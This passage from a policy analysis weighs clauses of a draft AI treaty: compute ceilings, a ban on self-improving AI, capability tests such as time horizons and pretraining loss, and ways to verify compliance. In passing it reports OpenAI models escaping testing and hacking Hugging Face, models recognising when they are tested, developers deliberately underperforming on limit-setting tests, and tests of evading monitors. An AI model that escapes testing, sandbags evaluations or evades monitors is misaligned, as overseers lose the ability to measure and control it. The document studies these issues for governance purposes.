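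Article 1 caps the computing power used to train each model, but not the total a company uses. A company could still use all its chips for thousands of smaller experiments, and a cap on its largest run might give it more reason to do so. Some valuable experiments also need very little computing power. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), developing FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the central calculations in a language model, took about 6 x 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring of training would begin under MIRI's draft.

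### Frontier models already below 10^26

New evidence from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, suggests that Article 1 would be partly out of date on the day it was signed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These include some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less than that, according to 凤凰网. The figure covers both pretraining and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion.

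The disclosure accompanied an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The article responds to an OpenAI proposal for limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and generate training data.

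Anthropic has an interest in this argument. Since June it has been calling for laws to cover large developers from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and the disclosure helps its case. But Anthropic knows how much compute it used, while outsiders have to guess.

The exceptions may be the most powerful models. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, believes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* he puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 x 10^27. If that is right, Article 1 would have stopped those models while allowing most of the Claude range. But if efficiency improved sixfold each year, models with the same capabilities could be trained within the limit after about 17 months.

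backslashN considers Anthropic's figures very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that even with the better methods found in 2026, a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take around 10^26. Negotiators would need to know whether he is right before setting a limit, and in the weeks after an incident they would probably have to rely on what developers told them.

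### MIRI's lower limits and its restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues set their limits low partly because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also expect methods to improve between the drafting of an agreement and its entry into force. Their ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would already rule out models that were close to the frontier in 2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model, took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 x 10^24. Ruiloba Portilla reports a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which covers developers adding training to an existing model.

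A lower limit would only delay the problem. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP after about 31 months what takes 10^26 today. That delay could be valuable, but the limit would keep weakening at the same rate.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well. Their agreement would ban work on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, along with research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Parties would enforce the ban through means including interviews and whistleblowers. If it worked, the efficiency gain in the example above would shrink, perhaps to little more than what researchers could achieve in secret. The drafters describe the restrictions as narrow, but governments would still have to treat some ordinary computer science as a crime.

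Miotti's draft instead requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, recognising that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. This approach requires much less scientific work but much more diplomacy. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the parties would have to agree on a large cut at every meeting, usually against the wishes of their own companies.

### When ordinary models cross the line

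A threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, training runs that were once exceptional become routine. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

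Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI projects that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year and spending on it about threefold. Better chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.5. The projection dates from May 2025 and may be too high. If more companies can stay competitive with runs below 10^26, as Anthropic says it has mostly done, fewer will exceed that threshold.

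When too many models exceed the computing threshold in a reporting law, companies and officials have more paperwork. Under Article 1, the same problem would stop many companies with no interest in dangerous capabilities from building the products they wanted. They would ask for exemptions, and governments that had already granted a few to the developers listed in the Annex would find it awkward to refuse.

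A mild version of this dispute already exists in American politics. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a federal bill that would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He wrote in an October post that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. He later put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

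People can agree that a threshold is out of date and still disagree about which way to move it. Anthropic wants American laws to start at 10^25, while researchers whom Ansari cites have recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Much of the disagreement is about what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a particular ability, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computing power to achieve. But if the main concern is the newest models, because nobody has had time to study them or prepare defences, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Article 1 does not specify which concern it addresses, so a review conference would have trouble deciding which change would be a correction.

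### How the United States rewrote its limits on computers and chips

American export controls have relied on numerical limits for decades, and officials have had to change both the numbers and the measures. In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second and required a licence to export the faster ones to certain countries. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the licence threshold was 7,000 in 1996 and had risen to 190,000 by 2002, because ordinary machines kept catching up with it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, with pictures of tanks because it was fast enough to fall under the controls. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the measure with one that better suited modern processors.

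The newer controls on AI chips had a different problem. Ansari cites a description of the October 2022 and October 2023 rules as the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced chips. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for calculating power and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same calculating power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 600.

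A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test. It also added a measure of computing power relative to a chip's area, so that manufacturers could not avoid the rule by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less computing power but fast memory. This made it poorly suited to training models but well suited to running them, just as that use was becoming more important. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed its sale again a few months later.

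In January 2025, another American rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, applied the 10^26 threshold to models themselves, as Kumar and Manning describe. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

The chip rules had to change because a company designed products to fall just below the limit. AI developers could likewise stop a training run at 9.9 x 10^25 FLOP and spend the rest of their budget on whatever the treaty did not count. The American corrections were fairly quick because one department could write them. National legislatures can also revise their laws after an incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen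 SB 53 after the hack*). But under Article 5 of the specimen agreement, any party whose companies benefited from a loophole could keep it open.

### A first filter or a ceiling

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they don't need to be accurate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use them to find models that might be risky, then examine those models with tests and risk assessments. The results would help determine what the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the two suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

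The researcher Sara Hooker criticised this approach in her 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, she objects that compute is a limited guide to risk because its link to capability is an observed pattern rather than a scientific law. Later developments have largely supported her. The jump from GPT-4o to o1, which came within months of her paper, would barely show up in a count of operations. Epoch AI now doubts that updating the threshold will be enough, because developers keep finding new uses for compute and nobody has a good understanding of how much each one adds to a model's abilities.

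Yet Epoch AI still considers compute a useful filter. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the largest budgets, and Ruiloba Portilla's finding that more training compute helps at every inference budget supports this. The main difficulty is where to set the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though they come from a leading developer. A threshold of 10^25 would probably catch more of them. It would also catch many harmless models, but each mistake would only lead to some testing and paperwork.

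This defence does little for Article 1, which sets a ceiling rather than a filter. Regulators can set a filter low because later tests will sort out the harmless models. No tests follow a ceiling, so it bans every harmless model above it, and negotiators will come under pressure to set it high. Dangerous models can then fall below it without anyone examining them.

An ageing ceiling would still slow progress somewhat. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models has been rising by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute were held fixed, they would expect better methods alone to add about 0.3 units a year. A year's progress might therefore take about 22 months under a ceiling that kept the largest training runs at their current size. This figure is again very uncertain, since their range for progress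 at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. A ceiling of 10^26 would also have less effect on developers already working below it.

Even in a hurry, negotiators could repair much of Article 1 by adding a few sentences. The compute total could cover all training that contributes to a model, regardless of who does it or what number format they use, as well as the compute used to generate its training data. Negotiators could also add a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, above which developers must notify their governments and allow tests.

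They could also make the ceiling fall every year unless the parties agree to keep it, so that a deadlock would tighten the limit instead of loosening it. Choosing the rate would be difficult. A sixfold cut each year would bring the ceiling down to 4.6 x 10^23 FLOP after three years, not far above what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If methods had improved only threefold a year, the treaty would by then ban models that would have needed only about an eighth of the original ceiling to train when it was set.

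## Limits on capability that depend on changing tests

A limit on what a model can do would avoid most of the counting problems in Article 1. It would apply however the developer trained the model, and better training methods would not weaken it. Some AI companies already set limits of this kind for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how they specify intolerable capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. To test for this, a company can ask novices, some with the model and some without, to simulate the main steps, and compare how often each group succeeds.

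Drafters who want a capability threshold must define the capability, choose a test for it, and replace the test as models improve. Article 2 of the specimen agreement bans AI "able to improve itself without human direction" but does none of these things.

### Hard cases for Article 2

Article 2 doesn't specify whether human direction means choosing the goals, understanding the work or just being able to stop it. Governments could therefore disagree about a laboratory where AI writes most of the code, proposes experiments and analyses the results, and people approve each step. One government could accept the approvals as human direction. Another could answer that a manager who approves 500 proposals in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each and is hardly directing anything.

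Governments could have this argument about Anthropic, which gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process Article 2 targets.) METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, but *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence.

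The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reads the same trend differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observing that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused this. The likely cause was reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.

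If Article 2 had been in force, Chinese officials could have cited METR's estimate and concluded that Claude was improving itself. American officials could have cited the other explanation, added that Anthropic's staff were still in charge, and concluded that the company had complied. Both sides could have been sincere, and more evidence might not have helped much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

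The word "able" causes a separate problem, because what a model can do depends on the software around it and on how long it may run. Suppose a model cannot run a research programme today, but could if someone wrote a program to coordinate hundreds of copies of it. If "able" means able with existing tools, the model is legal until someone writes that program, and then becomes illegal although its weights haven't changed. If it means able with any tool that someone might build, no test could show that a model is legal, and a cautious inspector would have to ban many frontier models.

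Article 2 also sets no minimum for the improvement, so a model that rewrote part of its own training code to run 2 percent faster would arguably violate the article.

Drafters could avoid some of these disputes by restricting an act instead of an ability. For example, they could forbid AI systems from starting a training run above 10^24 FLOP unless a named person had approved the plan. Officials could apply that rule without deciding what a model is capable of. But the rule would not cover the small experiments that lead to many new methods, and the named person could approve every plan without reading it.

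### Choosing a test

Testing directly for dangerous self-improvement would mean letting it happen, so testers would have to measure something related. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. Testers give a model tasks, mostly in software, and rate each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when Cotra made her forecasts in January, had a horizon of about five hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

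A limit of 40 hours would be less precise than it looks, though negotiators might like it because everyone understands a working week. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 40 hours might therefore have a true horizon as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. Researchers studying the trend can tolerate that error, but a treaty limit depends on the horizon itself.

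Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An official tracking a model's time horizon would therefore have trouble judging how close the model was to the limit.

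Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and he had to convert scores between scales, so the exact ratios may not mean much. But even a tenfold gap would let one delegation propose a test that put the newest models over the limit and another propose one that left them well below it.

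A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people do research with a model's help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is useful evidence about one narrow task, but people took part throughout, and Article 2 is about what AI can do without them.

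A legal limit would also change how developers approach these tests. Companies normally want high scores, so they search hard for the best way to use a model. Under Article 2 they would want low scores, which they could get by putting little effort into that search.

### How tests stop being informative

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, is an example of how quickly a test can become outdated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9 percent when researchers published the exam in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their results. A treaty signed in 2020 might have set its limit at 90 percent, more than twice the best score at the time. By 2025,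 that limit would have banned GPT-4.1, an ordinary commercial model, and MMLU scores would no longer have been able to distinguish it from much stronger models.

The statistics of exams explain why this happens. In a common model called item response theory, the chance P that a test-taker answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the test-taker's capability, D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73 percent. But if the model is already three units above the difficulty, one more unit raises its score only from 95 to 98 percent. On a 100-question test, luck alone could easily produce that difference. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so a test that every model fails cannot show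 how close they are to passing.

METR's time-horizon test had saturated by early 2026. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a 40-hour limit, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was legal. In mid-January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in early March, she thought this was much too low. Negotiators would need forecasts like hers to choose a limit.

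In November 2026 METR published an update with harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They still rated tasks by how long people take to do them, but added tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse on those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

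These results suggest that in November 2026 AI still needed people for an important part of research, which would help a developer accused of breaking Article 2 defend itself. But no model designed a useful evaluation, so the results on that task give little warning of when one will.

Longer tasks also take longer to prepare. If a task takes an expert three months, testers need three months to time a single attempt. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that pace, models' time horizons would grow by about two-thirds while the expert was working. Testers often have to guess the human time instead, which makes the results less certain.

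Under their safety policies, companies often justify releasing a model by arguing that its risk is below some upper bound, but a test supports that argument only while models fail it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on unsolved problems. These would be hard to use in a treaty, because nobody knows in advance how difficult they are or whether solving one would show a dangerous ability.

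### Combining tests into an index

Researchers can delay this ageing by combining many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, which places models and tests on one scale. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Researchers can therefore add hard tests as easy ones become useless, as long as enough models take both.

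The index is more precise than the time horizon, but a treaty that used it would still have close cases. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores up to the end of 2025, including 150.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. A limit of 150 would have banned GPT-5.1 and allowed Opus 4.5, although the uncertainty ranges for both models included 150. The range for Opus 4.5 ran from 146.6 to 152.6, which equals about five months of progress, since the best score had been rising by about 1.2 points a month since May 2024. The range for Opus 4.6 on METR's time horizon test is wider. It covers more than three doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

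However, an index does not specifically measure capability for self-improvement. Two models could have the same score even if one was better at law and the other at designing experiments.

### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposal

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and developers can measure it before later training begins. The loss is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

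Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross each one until they met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal is for companies rather than governments, but diplomats looking for a numerical limit after an incident could easily adopt it.

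Pachocki also released OpenAI's own loss figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

These figures could help negotiators, because loss has no maximum score for models to reach and has remained informative while many tests became obsolete. But loss has recently been falling worryingly fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one.

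Two other measures, the ECI and METR's capability index, show no matching break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, a skill that raises test scores but may leave loss unchanged. The loss data may themselves be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI took the test text from its own code and acknowledges that the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Diplomats might therefore see an emergency in 2026 if they relied on loss, but steady growth if they relied on an index.

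### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the loss curve for Claude. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, though, Kaplan thinks it has three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out:

- Loss does not register the gains from reinforcement learning.
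- Developers can change the number through the way they set up training or format the evaluation.
- A limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

His best evidence for the first drawback comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives their loss and their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and by oaoage.

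| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Epoch AI's own scores put the four OpenAI models in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on using Anthropic's version of the index.

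But all these models date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI was making most of its progress after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Loss may therefore be more informative about the models of 2026 than Kaplan's examples suggest. Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines implied.

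The second drawback may be harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Auditors might have to read the training code and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

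Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also worry that while a limit was in force, companies would continue to find better training methods without using them in their largest models. Progress could then jump if the limit ended or someone broke it. They also think it plausible that later training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a loss limit would not prevent what Article 2 is meant to prevent.

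They support the proposal anyway, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. A partial limit would still slow progress, and the companies could improve the standard as people found ways round it. This is a good argument for a voluntary standard, but a much weaker one for the specimen agreement, because Article 5 lets any party block an improvement.

### What negotiators could write in a few weeks

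Kaplan would combine three measures: a score for capability after all training, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the results for models that outsiders cannot use.

Negotiators could draft a limit on the capability score fairly quickly. They would need to name the version of the index, since o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and 147 on Epoch AI's. They would also have to name the testers, specify the tools and running time allowed, and decide what happens when the uncertainty range around a model's score includes the limit. Choosing the limit would be harder, because nobody knows at what score a model could improve itself.

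A limit on evading monitors would take longer. A test's result depends on which monitor the testers use, and developers should be free to replace a poor monitor with a better one. According to oaoage, Kaplan calls the evidence in his article preliminary and says that there is no established science of alignment (making AI behave as people intend).

The research speed-up is closest to the concern behind Article 2 but the hardest to turn into a rule. If the treaty had prohibited more than a doubling, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would not have settled whether Anthropic complied. METR also had the company's cooperation, which inspectors from a rival state might not get.

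A crisis conference could therefore adopt Kaplan's list of measures, but probably not numerical limits for them. It could require developers to report all three measures, give a technical committee 90 days to propose limits, and let that committee replace tests as they become outdated. The Security Council gave its monitoring committee a similar deadline in 2001.

In the meantime, the parties could use a rule that depends less on tests. Faisal reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Negotiators could agree on the number of days quickly. They would still need a test for which models advance the frontier, but if it wrongly included a harmless model, the developer would lose only a few weeks.

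## Commitments that no one can verify

Even if negotiators had time to define every term in Article 2 of the specimen agreement, neither China nor the United States could tell whether the other's laboratories were obeying it. Article 1 is much clearer but has the same weakness. An accountant with the right records could tell whether a company had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the company keeps those records on its own computers, and the agreement gives no other government the right to see them.

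A clear promise that nobody can check is a different problem from a vague one. If the parties promised not to build "excessively large" data centres, satellites could photograph the sites, but the parties could still argue for years about which were excessive. Better drafting would fix that problem but would do little for Article 1, which can't be verified without inspectors, equipment and permission to use them.

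### What verification requires

Checking a commitment takes something observable that changes when a party cheats, access to it, few enough mistakes, and time to respond.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards. Inspectors can count missiles, but a computer training an illegal model looks much like one training a legal model. Inspectors can also use satellites without anyone's permission, but they can read a company's training logs only with the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

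Inspectors can miss violations or raise false alarms, and when violations are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose inspectors screen 20,000 data centres, one of which is secretly breaking the rules. Their method has a 90 percent chance of flagging a guilty site and a 1 percent chance of flagging an innocent one. They would get about 200 false alarms, and each flagged site would have less than a 1-in-200 chance of being the guilty one. A government could hardly accuse a rival on that basis, though it could use the flagged sites to decide where to look next.

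An accurate warning about a secret project is of little use if it comes just before the project succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. But both countries keep installing chips, doubling their compute every six months, so after two years catching up would take only 5.7 months.

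If monitors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project, they have a 72 percent chance (1 − 0.9^12) of finding it within 12 months, but only a 47 percent chance within six. To reach 72 percent in six months, they would have to raise the monthly chance to 19 percent, which would presumably cost a lot more.

In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not a reliable basis for planning. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it would apply to the specimen agreement. That agreement does not limit how many chips a country installs, so verification that worked at signature could be inadequate two years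 later.

### What a rival can observe

Large data centres are the easiest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight published proposals by whether they keep monitored chips within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, or find undeclared chips. They expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for undeclared chips will fail first.

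Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state making a serious effort at secrecy could hide larger sites.

Sales records help too. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. New chips should be easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

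All this suits Article 1 fairly well. 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations at their rated speed, and longer in practice. A state that wanted to break the limit within a year would therefore probably need a site that satellites could find. But a site with a tenth as many chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within weeks. As algorithmic efficiency improves, negotiators have good reason to lower the limit, and each reduction makes violations harder to detect.

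Both the United States and China have known data centres large enough to break Article 1, so each would mainly need to know how the other used them. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to work if every chip is in a monitored building, because inspectors could shut the building down as a last resort. But they assess only technical feasibility, and letting Chinese inspectors shut down an American data centre would also raise problems of law, commerce and sovereignty.

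Outsiders have to use a model to learn what it can do. Good tests are hard to design, and Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that models are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them. Outsiders also cannot test a model they do not know exists. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, would treat an unexpectedly high score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a violation.

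Research into new ideas is even harder to observe. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger and more visible computer. Governments could also interview many of the people able to advance the frontier, who probably number only in the tens of thousands. Interviews will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because projects with fewer people have fewer potential whistleblowers.

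Intentions are even harder to verify. If a rule depends on whether managers really direct their laboratory's research or merely sign the forms, no instrument can measure compliance, so governments have to infer it from documents, conversations and spying.

| What a rival wants to know | Main methods | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data centres and chips are | Satellites, sales records, tracking new chips from the factory | Satellites and records are in use; full tracking needs manufacturers' cooperation |
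| How the chips are used | Inspectors, monitoring devices, rerunning declared training | Inspectors could start once trained and admitted; the technical methods need more research |
| What a model can do | Tests by outsiders | In use at willing companies; results are open to dispute |
| What researchers have discovered | Whistleblowers, interviews, automated review of code | Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soon; automated review needs safeguards |
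| What people intend | Documents, interviews, intelligence | In use, but seldom conclusive |

### What negotiators could arrange in weeks

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. He thinks whistleblower schemes, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed statements of compliance would be straightforward to introduce, but that checking how chips are used would first take significant research and development. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe the solutions for monitoring chips as "not yet finalized", with details and costs still to work out.

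Neither paper offers a timetable, but the Chemical Weapons Convention gives some idea of how long the institutional work can take. It opened for signature in January 1993, and its inspectors could begin work only after it took effect in April 1997. Part of the delay was due to slow ratification, but a preparatory commission also needed time to recruit and train inspectors and write their procedures. AI inspectors would also have to develop some of their methods, whereas chemists already knew how to test for nerve gas.

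A conference lasting three weeks could still do more than the specimen agreement does. It could adopt several measures that depend on existing methods:

- Each party would declare its data centres above 10 megawatts, and others would compare the list with satellite images.
- The parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the 1970s.
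- Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, with someone from the researcher's own country overseeing the conversation.
- Governments would protect and reward whistleblowers, and could offer asylum to them and their families.

The parties could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to inspect any facility at short notice. No state has ever used that right, so negotiators shouldn't expect much from it alone. With these additions, other parties could check much about where large data centres were and some of how their owners used them, but almost nothing about compliance with Article 2. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban dealt with a similar gap by leaving out the explosions they could not agree how to monitor.

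### METR's assessment of Anthropic

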